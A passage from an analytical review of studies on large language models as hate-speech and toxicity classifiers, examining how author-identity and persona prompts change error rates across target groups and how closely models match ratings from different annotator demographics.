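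Stating that the author was an outsider made the models flag outsiders' posts more readily, but not distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones any better. The share of harmful posts caught rose from 64% to 80% for GPT-3.5 and from 54% to 80% for Llama 2. But their precision was only 83% and 79%, and flagging outsiders' posts at random would have given about 82%, the share that were harmful.

Some posts show that the writer belongs to the group, for example by using "us" for it. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use such clues, because F1 never exceeded 0.24 on these 464 posts. But the reported recall figures imply that only 15 of the posts were harmful, and F1 tends to be low when harmful posts are so rare. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 81% of all harmless posts by group members. The model may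 therefore have used the clues to some extent, though these posts could also have been easier to classify for other reasons.

Later tests also give mixed results. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight LLMs and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Their longer prompt told the models to assume that the post's author belonged to the community, and also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. This improved F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The prompt added the author's identity and the definitions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

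The annotators assumed that every post's author belonged to the community, but the shorter prompt didn't mention this. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the models the same question as the annotators. Even so, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system, both with the longer prompt, beat the 59% accuracy that a system would get by calling every post reclaimed. All the systems did worst on the n-word. The paper appeared in November 2026 but tested much older LLMs, and newer ones may do better.

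The F1 of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the prompt stated that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. This was the largest gain in the test. The model's average predicted probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses of slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain therefore came from flagging less overall, which makes the model more likely to miss real abuse.

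The most favourable results come from conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a simulated post at once to estimate the effect of each. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o's judgments of reclaimed slurs, like those of human annotators, depended on the poster's race. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared models with 1,854 people and found that larger models' decisions closely matched human judgments, although biases related to demographics and particular words remained.

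These results are compatible with those of Kamruzzaman and Kim. An author's race can help explain a reclaimed slur, but it is irrelevant to most other posts, where mentioning it may only trigger a stereotype. An operator who adds the author's race to every prompt could correct errors on reclaimed slurs but introduce new errors on other posts.

### When the platform does not know the author

The tests supply the user's identity, which platforms often don't know. A platform could try to infer it from the user's posts, but dialect is an unreliable guide to race, and inferring sexuality raises similar problems. For a research competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*) trained a model to predict whether users belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then used what it had learned to help classify their Italian and Spanish posts. The results were statistically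 comparable to those of an ordinary BERT-based classifier without this step.

Inferring whether a writer belongs to a group can cause many errors, even if the inference is fairly accurate. Suppose that members write 250 of 1,000 posts containing a slur, and that a tool recognises 90% of members' posts but also attributes 10% of outsiders' posts to members. It will attribute 300 posts to members, 75 of them wrongly. If 82.4% of outsiders' posts are harmful, as in Dorn and colleagues' dataset, about 62 harmful posts will be judged by the more lenient standard meant for members. The tool will also miss 25 members' posts, which will be held to the stricter standard.

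Inferring users' identities can also harm people whose posts the platform leaves up. Dorn and colleagues note that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can be dangerous if they conceal it for safety. A database of inferred identities creates this risk if it leaks or a government demands access, even when the inferences are wrong.

Asking users to state their identity avoids having to guess it, but requires people to disclose something private to be treated fairly. It also gives abusive users a reason to lie, since anyone can add a line to their profile before posting a slur if that makes the classifier more lenient.

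## Persona prompts and errors across target groups

A persona prompt tells a classifier whose judgment to imitate, not who wrote the post. Researchers have tested whether persona prompts reduce disparities between target groups.

### Building a persona prompt

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the prompts used in 47 papers. Some prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some open with a short interview in which the persona states her gender and ethnicity. The demographic information can come from a name such as "Ms. Garcia", from a plain description, or from labelled categories like "a person of gender 'female'". Combining these options gives nine types of persona prompt.

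The way a prompt describes a persona affects the results. Lutz and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions and answer survey questions as different personas. Prompts that used names or an interview format led to fewer stereotypes and to survey answers closer to those of the real groups. In some conditions, up to 10.5% of the texts written as Hispanic personas were not in English, although every prompt was. The study did not cover toxicity classification, but there too, a result obtained with "You are a Muslim" may not hold for an interview prompt.

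To measure a persona's effect on toxicity labels, researchers give a model the same posts with and without the persona and score both sets of answers against the same gold labels. They then compare error rates for each target group to see whether the gap between groups has changed. To test whether the persona brings the model closer to the ratings of the group it names, they need that group's own ratings.

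### Twenty-one personas and 500 posts

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three models from 2025: GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. The test set was 500 posts from HateXplain, whose gold labels are majority votes of three annotators. The label was "normal" for 301 posts, "offensive" for 75 and "hate speech" for 124.

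Each persona had a single trait:

| Category | Personas |
|---|---|
| Age | 15, 35, 65 |
| Education | None, high school, higher education |
| Gender | Male, female |
| Loneliness | Not lonely, somewhat lonely |
| Politics | Left-wing, centrist, right-wing |
| Race | White, Black, Asian |
| Religion | Christian, Muslim, Jewish, atheist, Hindu |

The baseline prompt asked the model to reason step by step, choose a label and list the words that led to it. The persona prompt asked for the same things, but also told the model to imagine being a real person with the trait, whose whole life had been shaped by it, and to consider how it might affect that person's emotions and sensitivities. Yang and colleagues ran every prompt three times.

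The main measure was mean absolute error, which treats the labels as steps on a scale. Calling a normal post offensive is an error of one step, and calling it hate speech is an error of two. Scores are multiplied by 100, so an average error of 0.64 steps appears as 64.

Eleven of the 21 personas significantly reduced Mistral's error, while 16 significantly increased Qwen3's. GPT-OSS stayed closest to its baseline. Chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 21 tests at the 5% level, so it is unlikely to explain either pattern.

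Mistral's error fell from 71.7 without a persona to 55.1 with the atheist persona, 55.2 with the "not lonely" persona and 56.4 with the white one. The "not lonely" persona did about as well as the best one, although being "not lonely" has no obvious connection with any group the posts attack. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the role-play instructions rather than the demographic trait. The experiment did not include a control prompt with the same instructions but no trait, which could have tested this.

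Many of Mistral's wrong labels may also have moved closer to the correct ones while remaining wrong. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, does not measure how far a wrong label is from the correct one. Mistral's macro-F1 was 45.6% without a persona and 45.9% on average with one.

All three models over-flagged posts with every persona. GPT-OSS labelled more than half of the offensive posts as hate speech with almost every persona. Changing the persona changed how strictly a model judged posts, but did not bring its labels close to the annotators' labels. The annotators labelled 60% of the posts normal, while Mistral labelled only 12% normal with a left-wing persona, 18% with a centrist persona and 21% with a right-wing persona.

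Yang and colleagues also compared the words the models listed as reasons (their rationales) with the words annotators had highlighted. They used only the 199 offensive and hateful posts, because annotators highlight nothing in normal ones. No persona significantly improved the overlap for any model, and several made it significantly worse. Mistral's labels therefore improved without a matching improvement in its stated reasons.

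The personas within a category mostly agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.81 and 0.86 in every category. For Mistral, it was at least 0.83 in every category except politics, where it was 0.57. For Qwen3, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.66.

Some of the disagreement is probably random. The models ran with their default settings, which allow some randomness, so a model given the same persona could label the same post differently in different runs. When prompted to answer as a person with no formal education, GPT-OSS labeled "antifa are the real nazis man" offensive in one run and hate speech in another.

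Other differences seem to come from stereotypes. One post joked that white South Africans manage to look corporate even in swimming costumes, and its gold label was hate speech. GPT-OSS also labeled it hate speech when prompted to answer as a person with higher education. It labeled the post "offensive" as a left-winger or a person with no formal education, and "normal" as a right-winger. For the persona with no formal education, it wrote its reasoning in a caricature of uneducated speech, including "I ain't never been to school much".

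Yang and colleagues conclude that models remain biased between annotator groups with or without a persona in the prompt. They base this on labels for film review sentiment and commonsense questions, not hate speech. HateXplain doesn't record its annotators' demographics, so it can't show whether the same bias affects toxicity labels.

### Did the gap between target groups change?

HateXplain does record which groups a post targets. This table shows GPT-OSS's mean absolute error for different sets of posts, with no persona and with the "Black" persona, its best overall:

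| Posts about | Number of posts | No persona | "Black" persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 142 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 6.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | 171 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 5.3 |
| Religion | 101 | 47.2 | 39.9 | 7.3 |
| No target group | 294 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 12.5 |

The persona reduced the error in every set, but it did not narrow the gap between posts about gender and posts about religion. That gap was 16.9 points without the persona (64.1 − 47.2) and 18.1 points with it (58.0 − 39.9).

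The 1.2-point increase is too small to show that the gap widened. With the persona, results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 points for gender and 1.7 for religion. If these variations are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is √(3.8² + 1.7²), or about 4.2 points, and the small number of posts adds more uncertainty. The sets also overlap, since a post can target more than one kind of group. The "Black" persona was the best of 21 on these same posts, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new ones.

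The mix of labels can also create differences in error between groups. Because the models over-flag, they make their largest errors on normal posts, so a set with more normal posts will have a higher error even if the model treats all groups alike. Suppose the average error is 90 on normal posts and 30 on all others, regardless of the group they mention. A set with 60% normal posts has an error of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66, and one with 30% normal posts has an error of 48. If a persona reduces the error on normal posts to 80, the two figures become 60 and 45. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 15, although the model treats the groups alike both with and without the persona. Posts without a target group have the highest errors in the table because most of them are normal.

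The "Black" persona helped least with posts about race or ethnicity, although the differences are within the noise. If a persona worked by giving the model a group's knowledge, it should help most with posts about that group. For Mistral, the same three personas (white, atheist and "not lonely") were best for posts about race and for posts about religion.

Qwen3's results suggest that a persona can move errors between groups while barely changing the overall error. The "not lonely" persona changed the overall error only from 58.8 to 58.7, but lowered it from 75.8 to 69.4 on posts without a target group and from 56.4 to 54.2 on posts about gender. On posts about religion, however, all 21 personas raised the error, from 44.2 to at least 49.8. "Not lonely" was not among the three best personas for these posts, so its error must have been at least the third best's 51.2.

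The gap between gender and religion therefore fell from 12.2 points to 3.0 or less, mainly because Qwen3 became worse at judging posts about religion. Its baseline for those posts varied by 3.7 points between runs, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Reporting only the gap would make the result look like an improvement.

### Personas from inside and outside the target group

The more direct test matches the persona to the group under attack. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, expected models to behave as social psychology predicts people would. A model given a persona from the target group (an in-group persona) should catch more hate but also flag more harmless texts, while a model given a persona from outside the group should miss more hate. They used 1,200 machine-generated texts from ToxiGen, about 200 for each of six target groups, and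 paired each group with a majority persona, such as a Catholic persona for texts about Muslims.

The short prompt stated only an identity and the job of data annotator. For the detailed prompt, the system took keywords from the text, searched Wikipedia for them and wrote a biography from the results. One persona, written for a text arguing that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, was Mrs Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small town who favours stricter border controls. Her biography therefore includes an opinion on the subject of the text as well as a demographic group.

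Each cell below shows the false-positive rate followed by the false-negative rate, both in per cent. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Target group | No persona | Short in-group persona | Short out-group persona | Detailed in-group persona | Detailed in-group persona, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 8.3 / 33.3 | 5.5 / 42.2 | 4.6 / 44.4 | 12.0 / 26.7 | 1.9 / 56.5 |
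| Mexicans | 3.1 / 62.1 | 3.1 / 69.9 | 3.1 / 72.8 | 4.3 / 46.9 | 2.0 / 67.0 |
| Muslims | 5.1 / 47.8 | 5.1 / 58.6 | 4.0 / 61.3 | 6.1 / 59.5 | 4.1 / 60.6 |
| Jews | 17.4 / 49.5 | 8.6 / 60.2 | 9.7 / 60.2 | 16.1 / 51.6 | 8.7 / 78.9 |
| LGBTQ people | 2.8 / 59.6 | 1.9 / 64.9 | 1.0 / 74.5 | 6.7 / 37.2 | 1.9 / 48.4 |
| Women | 3.5 / 45.7 | 1.8 / 59.8 | 1.8 / 68.5 | 5.3 / 31.5 | 2.6 / 41.8 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 14.6 / 28.8 | 6.8 / 27.7 | 8.7 / 30.1 | 11.8 / 32.8 | 6.8 / 37.1 |

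Gajewska and colleagues emphasise that short in-group personas led to less missed hate than out-group personas for five of the six groups, and the same amount for Jews. But for all six groups, Gemini missed less hate without a persona than with either kind. Its F1 was also higher without one, although the paper describes the baseline as typically falling between the two personas.

The short in-group personas barely narrowed the gap in false negatives, from 28.8 points to 27.7. The gap in false positives more than halved, from 14.6 points to 6.8, mainly because Gemini flagged about eight fewer harmless texts about Jews. But the share of hateful texts about Jews that it missed rose from 49.5% to 60.2%. Averaged over the six groups, false positives fell from 6.7% to 4.3% and false negatives rose from 49.7% to 59.3%, so the personas mostly made Gemini flag fewer texts.

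The case for using detailed personas is stronger. Compared with using no persona, they lowered Gemini's miss rate by 22 percentage points for LGBTQ people, 15 for Mexicans, 14 for women and 7 for Black people. The false positive rate rose by no more than 4 points for any group. But the miss rate rose by 12 points for Muslims and 2 for Jews, and the widest gap in miss rates between groups grew from 28.8 points to 32.8. The increase for Muslims comes from about 13 texts and could partly be due to chance.

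The benefit of a detailed persona may come from the added information rather than the shared identity. For texts about Black people, the detailed white persona missed 17.8% of the hateful texts, compared with 26.7% for the detailed Black persona, and flagged slightly fewer harmless ones. The detailed straight persona also missed less hate against LGBTQ people than the LGBTQ persona did, but it flagged 22.8% of the harmless texts.

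GPT-4.1-mini was tested only with detailed personas, so its results can't show whether a persona widened or narrowed the gaps in its error rates between target groups. But an in-group persona does not guarantee sensitivity to hate against that group. With the Jewish persona, the model missed 78.9% of the hateful texts about Jews, the same share as with the Catholic persona.

### Consulting a simulated community member

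A later system gave the strongest evidence that such methods can narrow a disparity. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash both as a moderator and as a set of simulated community members. The moderator receives a text and the name of its target group, then answers "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "unsure". If the moderator requests advice, the system searches Wikipedia for background on the group and builds a persona from the results. The persona assesses the text, and the moderator makes the final decision.

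The test used 100 ToxiGen texts for each of six groups. The table gives the false-negative rates:

| Target group | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Moderator with community personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Asians | 78% | 46% | 32% |
| Jews | 65% | 54% | 25% |
| Muslims | 67% | 44% | 21% |
| Women | 55% | 41% | 29% |
| LGBTQ people | 57% | 41% | 23% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 53 points | 36 points | 12 points |

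The gap narrowed because misses fell for every group compared with the plain prompt, and fell most for the groups where the model had done worst. The average false-positive rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%. With 100 texts per group, the individual rates are uncertain, but the drop in the gap from 53 points to 12 is too large to dismiss as noise.

The personas' contribution is harder to isolate. Step-by-step reasoning without a persona already reduced the gap to 36 points. The full system also adds the Wikipedia material, a second opinion and the name of the target group, which a platform would have to identify first.

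When Gajewska and colleagues ran the moderator without the community personas, it missed between 36% and 100% of the hateful texts, depending on the group. But this also removed the Wikipedia material and the consultation. The moderator alone missed more hateful texts than the plain prompt did for three of the six groups, including LGBTQ people, for whom it missed all of them. It flagged no harmless texts about any group. This may be because "unsure" answers, which would normally lead to a consultation, counted as "not hate speech". A fairer comparison would give a second model the same background material but no persona.

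### When the persona takes sides

Political personas show more clearly that a persona can change which group a classifier protects. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. They then selected 400 personas with extreme positions for each model and had the model classify harmful content using those personas.

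The personas hardly affected overall accuracy. On 10,000 texts about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. Qwen2.5-32B went from 80.8% to 81.3%.

On 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all hateful according to their gold labels, the models' errors depended on the persona's political side. With a left-wing persona, Llama 3.1 70B missed 39% of the hate against left-wingers and 37% of the hate against right-wingers. With a right-wing persona, it missed 59% of the hate against left-wingers and 24% of the hate against right-wingers. Switching from the left-wing to the right-wing persona widened the gap from 2 to 35 percentage points, because the model missed more attacks on the persona's opponents and fewer on its allies. Qwen2.5-32B showed a weaker version of this pattern.

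With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing personas flagged more hate than right-wing personas did, whichever political group was targeted. The personas shifted the model's general flagging threshold rather than favoring one political side.

Civelli and colleagues report no results without a persona for these Reddit posts, so the experiment can't show which persona is closer to the model's ordinary behaviour. None of the posts are harmless, so the false-positive rates are unknown. Still, the experiment shows that stable accuracy on a general test is poor evidence that a persona doesn't change how errors are distributed across target groups.

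Demographic personas had fewer effects of this kind in an earlier experiment with small models. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) used about 136,000 human ratings from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each rating, they gave a model the rater's demographic traits and asked it to label the same comment. They then checked 1,950 combinations of a persona's trait and a target group. In Solar, the model they analysed in most detail, only 65 (3.3%) showed a significant difference between personas with and without the trait.

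The exceptions could be large. When comments targeted bisexual people, Christian and non-Christian personas gave different labels in 27% of cases, and the Christian personas gave the milder label in about 92% of those.

### Personality instead of demographics

A persona without demographic traits can also change a classifier's decisions. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) tested personas based on the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test with limited scientific support. Each type has a four-letter code, with letters such as E for extraverted or I for introverted. The prompt included a type, its official description and a question about whether a text was hate speech. The experiment used three datasets and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

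Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers for 63% of the 20,620 tweets in one dataset when the persona in its prompt changed from ENFP to ESFP, two Myers-Briggs types that differ by one letter. With the ESFP persona, the model always assigned "yes" a higher probability than "no", so it labeled every tweet hate speech. Answers hardly differed between other pairs of types. For INTJ and ISTJ, which are also one letter apart, they differed on only 8% of tweets.

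Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 people to state their personality type and judge 20 tweets. People's answers varied much less by type than the model's did. The direction of the difference could also change. People who described themselves as "feeling" types tended to flag more tweets than "thinking" types, whereas in the models the "thinking" personas gave higher scores to "yes".

The experiment did not test the model without a persona or compare target groups, so it can't show how personality personas affect disparities between groups. With the ESFP persona, any gap in misses between groups would disappear, but only because the model flagged all 20,620 tweets.

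## Whose ratings a classifier reproduces, with and without a persona

To test whether a persona makes a model judge text as members of the named group would, researchers need ratings from real members of that group. Error rates for different target groups can't show this. A few datasets record who gave each rating, so they can show which annotator group a model matches by default and whether naming a group in the prompt brings the model's ratings closer to that group's.

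### Same average, different ratings

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how 23 open-weight models rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The offensiveness task, the closest of the three to toxicity, uses 1,500 comments from POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by people in the United States. Annotators rated each comment from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive").

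One of the comments attacks religious old men for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it. The table shows their ratings and the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to each rating:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model, no persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Model, "man" persona | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
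| Model, "woman" persona | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Both groups gave the comment an average rating of 2.5, but the men all found it mildly offensive, while two women saw nothing wrong with it and one gave it the highest rating. A model that reproduced only the average would not show this difference.

Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions, using the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the probability by one step costs 0.1, and moving it by two steps costs 0.2. For five ordered ratings, the formula is:

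EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the model's probability of a rating of 1, P₂ its probability of a rating of 2 or lower, and so on. The Q values are the same quantities for the annotators. The largest possible distance is 4, when the model puts all its probability on one end of the scale and all the annotators choose the other. The similarity score s turns this into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

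s = 1 − EMD / 4

For the four men, the Q values are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. Without a persona, the model's P values are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The EMD is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, so s is 0.76. With the "man" persona, the P values are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, the EMD falls to 0.35, and s rises to 0.91. The change in s under a persona, Δs, is positive if the persona moves the model's ratings towards those of the group it names and negative if it moves them away. In this example, Δs is about 0.155.

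The "woman" persona raises s for the four women only from 0.64 to 0.675. It also lowers the model's average rating from 3.47 to 1.20, which is further from the women's average of 2.5. The persona therefore appears slightly helpful when measured by s but harmful when measured by the difference in averages.

The score s works poorly when few people from a group rate a text. POPQUORN has about eight offensiveness ratings per comment, and often only one comes from a Black or an Asian annotator. A single rating can't show how much a group's ratings vary, so s then favours models that choose a middle rating over models that reproduce the group's real spread. For example, suppose the percentages for women in the table held for all women, but only one randomly chosen woman rated each comment. A model that gave exactly those percentages would have an average s of 0.56, while a model that always answered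 3 would have 0.63.

As a check, Occhipinti and colleagues also calculated how often a model's most likely rating matched the group's most common one, a measure that doesn't depend on how spread out the model's probabilities are. The effect of personas was in the same direction as before for 14 of 16 groups.

### Which annotators models match by default

Without a persona and with the three tasks combined, every model matched college-educated annotators better than those with less education. Most of the 12 instruction-tuned models also matched White annotators best. Their average s was 0.047 higher for White than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one step. The gaps between men and women averaged less than 0.01.

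These defaults are weaker when only offensiveness ratings are considered. The gap between White and Black annotators shrinks to 0.023, and nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models match White annotators more closely. The education pattern reverses, with nine of the 12 most closely matching annotators who have a high-school education or less. A toxicity classifier therefore may not reproduce the views of college graduates, even though models do so on other tasks.

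In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with POPQUORN's annotators by measuring the distance between a model's rating and a group's average rating. On the five-point offensiveness scale, GPT-4's ratings were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' average ratings than from White annotators'. Six of the nine models were significantly further from Black annotators, two showed no clear difference, and one, Tulu2-7B, was closer to Black annotators.

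Some of this gap is probably due to the small number of ratings from Black annotators. Of the eight or so ratings per comment, about six come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. A single rating varies more than an average of six, so even a model with no leaning towards either group would usually be further from the Black annotator's rating than from the White average. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The racial gaps shrank, but they did not disappear in any instruction-tuned model.

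*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) looked for patterns that hold across datasets by comparing ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted without personas, with 219,359 individual human ratings from five datasets. The only consistent difference was that both models' ratings correlated less with Black annotators' ratings than with White annotators'. The models' ratings were closer to women's in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. They were closer to White annotators' ratings than to Hispanic annotators' in two datasets, but closer to Hispanic annotators' in a third.

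Even the consistent difference varied in size. GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of White annotators and 0.42 with those of Black annotators in POPQUORN, but at 0.47 and 0.42 in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The small number of Black annotators also affects these correlations. It matters less when each rating counts separately. The gap is modest in that analysis, where the odds that a model exactly matched an annotator's rating were 7% lower for Black annotators than for White annotators.

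Sexism is one topic on which models seem to agree more with women than with men. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) compared five models' labels with those that three women and three men gave to each of 7,958 tweets. All five models agreed more with the women. On Krippendorff's alpha, GPT-3.5 scored 0.415 with women and 0.371 with men, and GPT-4o scored 0.228 and 0.191. Women called 46% of the tweets sexist and men 45%, so the gap was not simply due to women flagging more tweets.

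The results for age had no such pattern. GPT-3.5 agreed most with annotators over 45 and GPT-4o with those aged 18 to 22. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also reports that different models resemble different demographic groups, even on the same dataset. Changing models may therefore change whose judgment the classifier reproduces.

### Text difficulty and annotator sensitivity

A model can appear to favour a group of annotators because they happened to rate easier texts. Suppose a model's rating matches an annotator's on 80% of easy texts and 50% of difficult ones, regardless of the annotator's race. If 70% of the texts White annotators rated were easy, compared with 40% of the texts Black annotators rated, the model would match White annotators 71% of the time and Black annotators 62% of the time, a nine-point gap due entirely to which texts each group rated.

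Alipour and colleagues tested this explanation and two others. They measured a text's difficulty by how widely its ratings varied, an annotator's sensitivity by how offensive they found a text compared with its other raters, and an annotator's agreement with their demographic group by how close their ratings were to the group's average. Models matched annotators less often on difficult texts and more often when the annotators were sensitive or agreed with their group.

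A statistical model with only the dataset and the annotators' gender and ethnicity explained very little of the variation in matches, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (0 means the model explains nothing). Adding difficulty, sensitivity, agreement and the annotator's own rating raised it to 0.213. With these factors included, the odds of a match were still 11% lower for Black than for White annotators, compared with 7% lower without them.

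The increase in fit overstates how much these factors explain, because Alipour and colleagues calculated them from the same ratings they then tried to predict. An annotator whose rating of a text differs from everyone else's will usually disagree with the model too. Sensitivity is also hard to separate from demographics. If experience of racism leads some Black annotators to rate hostile comments as more offensive, controlling for sensitivity removes part of the difference that the analysis is meant to find.

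### What personas did to offensiveness ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues then added personas with one or two traits, in sentences such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." Across all groups and tasks, the personas had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned models. Five of the 12 moved closer to the annotators, five moved further away and two hardly changed.

That average includes groups for which personas lowered s. On offensiveness, the "Black" persona lowered s for Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step further from their ratings. The persona of a Black woman lowered s by 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132), and the persona of a woman lowered it by 0.035.

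To see why, we can compare how much each group's ratings differ from the overall human average with how much the persona changed the models' ratings. The values are on a scale from 0 to 1, where neighbouring ratings are 0.25 apart.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
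| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.011 |

Black annotators do find the comments more offensive than the average annotator does, but the persona moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings about 50% too far. For women, the persona created a difference that hardly exists in the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the personas move models towards a stereotype of the group.

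Exaggeration alone can't explain the whole loss. If a model had started at the overall human average, 0.052 below that of Black annotators, a shift of 0.080 would have left it 0.028 above theirs, closer than before. Instead, s fell by 0.074, nearly the full size of the shift, which suggests that the models already rated the comments as more offensive than Black annotators did and that the persona moved them further away. For women, a shift of 0.039 lowered s by 0.035, which fits the same explanation.

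The results for individual models and personas support this. On offensiveness, the more a persona raised a model's ratings, the more its match with the group fell (correlation −0.93). On politeness, a persona that raised the ratings usually improved the match, because models without personas gave emails an average politeness of 0.38, against 0.58 among humans. Only 5 of 11 personas moved the models in the direction in which the group differs from the average, so the others could improve the match only by correcting a general error in the models' ratings.

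Rewording the persona as a short interview did not help in the experiment by Occhipinti and colleagues. It made the average effect on instruction-tuned models negative for all 16 groups. Lutz and colleagues had found that this format brought models' survey answers closer to those of real groups.

### Base models and instruction tuning

Eleven of the instruction-tuned models also exist as base models. Across all tasks, personas moved the base models closer to every group's ratings, by 0.014 on average. Base models spread their probability more evenly over the five ratings, which can raise s even if the model is no better at picking the group's rating. But the share of texts on which the likeliest rating was correct also rose by 3.2 percentage points, so the spread does not fully explain the gain.

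The two models in each pair share the same initial training, so personas probably affect them differently because of the training that follows. Instruction tuning usually combines examples of good answers with training on human preferences and on refusing harmful requests. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the models only before and after all of it, so their results don't identify which part is responsible. The instruction-tuned models also received the prompts as a chat, while the base models received them as plain text.

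The gains also don't show that base models capture the groups' views better. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings are 0.052 above the average, but the "Black" persona raised the base models' ratings by only 0.005. Most other personas lowered the ratings, which helped because the base models' ratings were also too high without a persona.

Comparing two personas with each other removes this general shift. Black annotators rate the comments' offensiveness 0.070 higher than White annotators do, and the base models rated it 0.075 higher with the "Black" persona than with the "White" one. In the instruction-tuned models, the difference was 0.106. Black annotators also rate politeness 0.029 higher than White annotators do, but the base models rated it 0.032 lower with the "Black" persona than with the "White" one, so their close match on offensiveness may be partly luck.

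An operator would gain little by switching to a base model. Without personas, the instruction-tuned models' average s was 0.077 higher than the base models', more than five times the base models' gain from personas. Larger models also matched annotators better than smaller ones, but did not gain more from personas.

### Earlier persona tests on annotator ratings

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of 17 models on seven datasets, found that demographic prompts had large but unpredictable effects. The prompts changed more than 80% of one model's labels on some data, but did not make the labels much more accurate. On a toxicity dataset, describing the annotator in the prompt raised the share of individual annotators' ratings that InstructGPT predicted correctly from 43% to 44%, and raised OPT-IML's share from 42% to 45%.

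Sun and colleagues found that naming a race in the prompt could move a model's ratings closer to that group's or further away. For offensiveness, asking for a Black person's rating brought three of the nine models closer to Black annotators, moved three further away and had no clear effect on the other three. Asking for a White person's rating brought eight of the nine closer to White annotators, whom most models already matched best.

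One of the three improvements for Black annotators is doubtful. GPT-3.5 gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 1.3% when it mentioned nobody. Its better score is based only on the comments it did rate, which may have been easier. An evaluation that leaves out unrated comments can make a persona look useful even when it stops the classifier from rating most comments.

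### Personas that improved the match

*Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers used Social Bias Frames, a collection of about 44,000 social media posts that annotators labelled as offensive or not. They tested eight models, four of them with extra training in reasoning, on eight combinations of gender and race, for 64 comparisons.

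Their default prompt described the model as an expert in linguistic analysis and defined a post as offensive if it could offend anyone. They compared it with three alternatives:

- A persona prompt kept the definition and told the model to imagine how it would feel about the post as, for example, an Asian man.
- An optimized prompt started from the persona. GPT-4o criticised and rewrote it repeatedly, using 100 labelled examples for training and 100 for validation.
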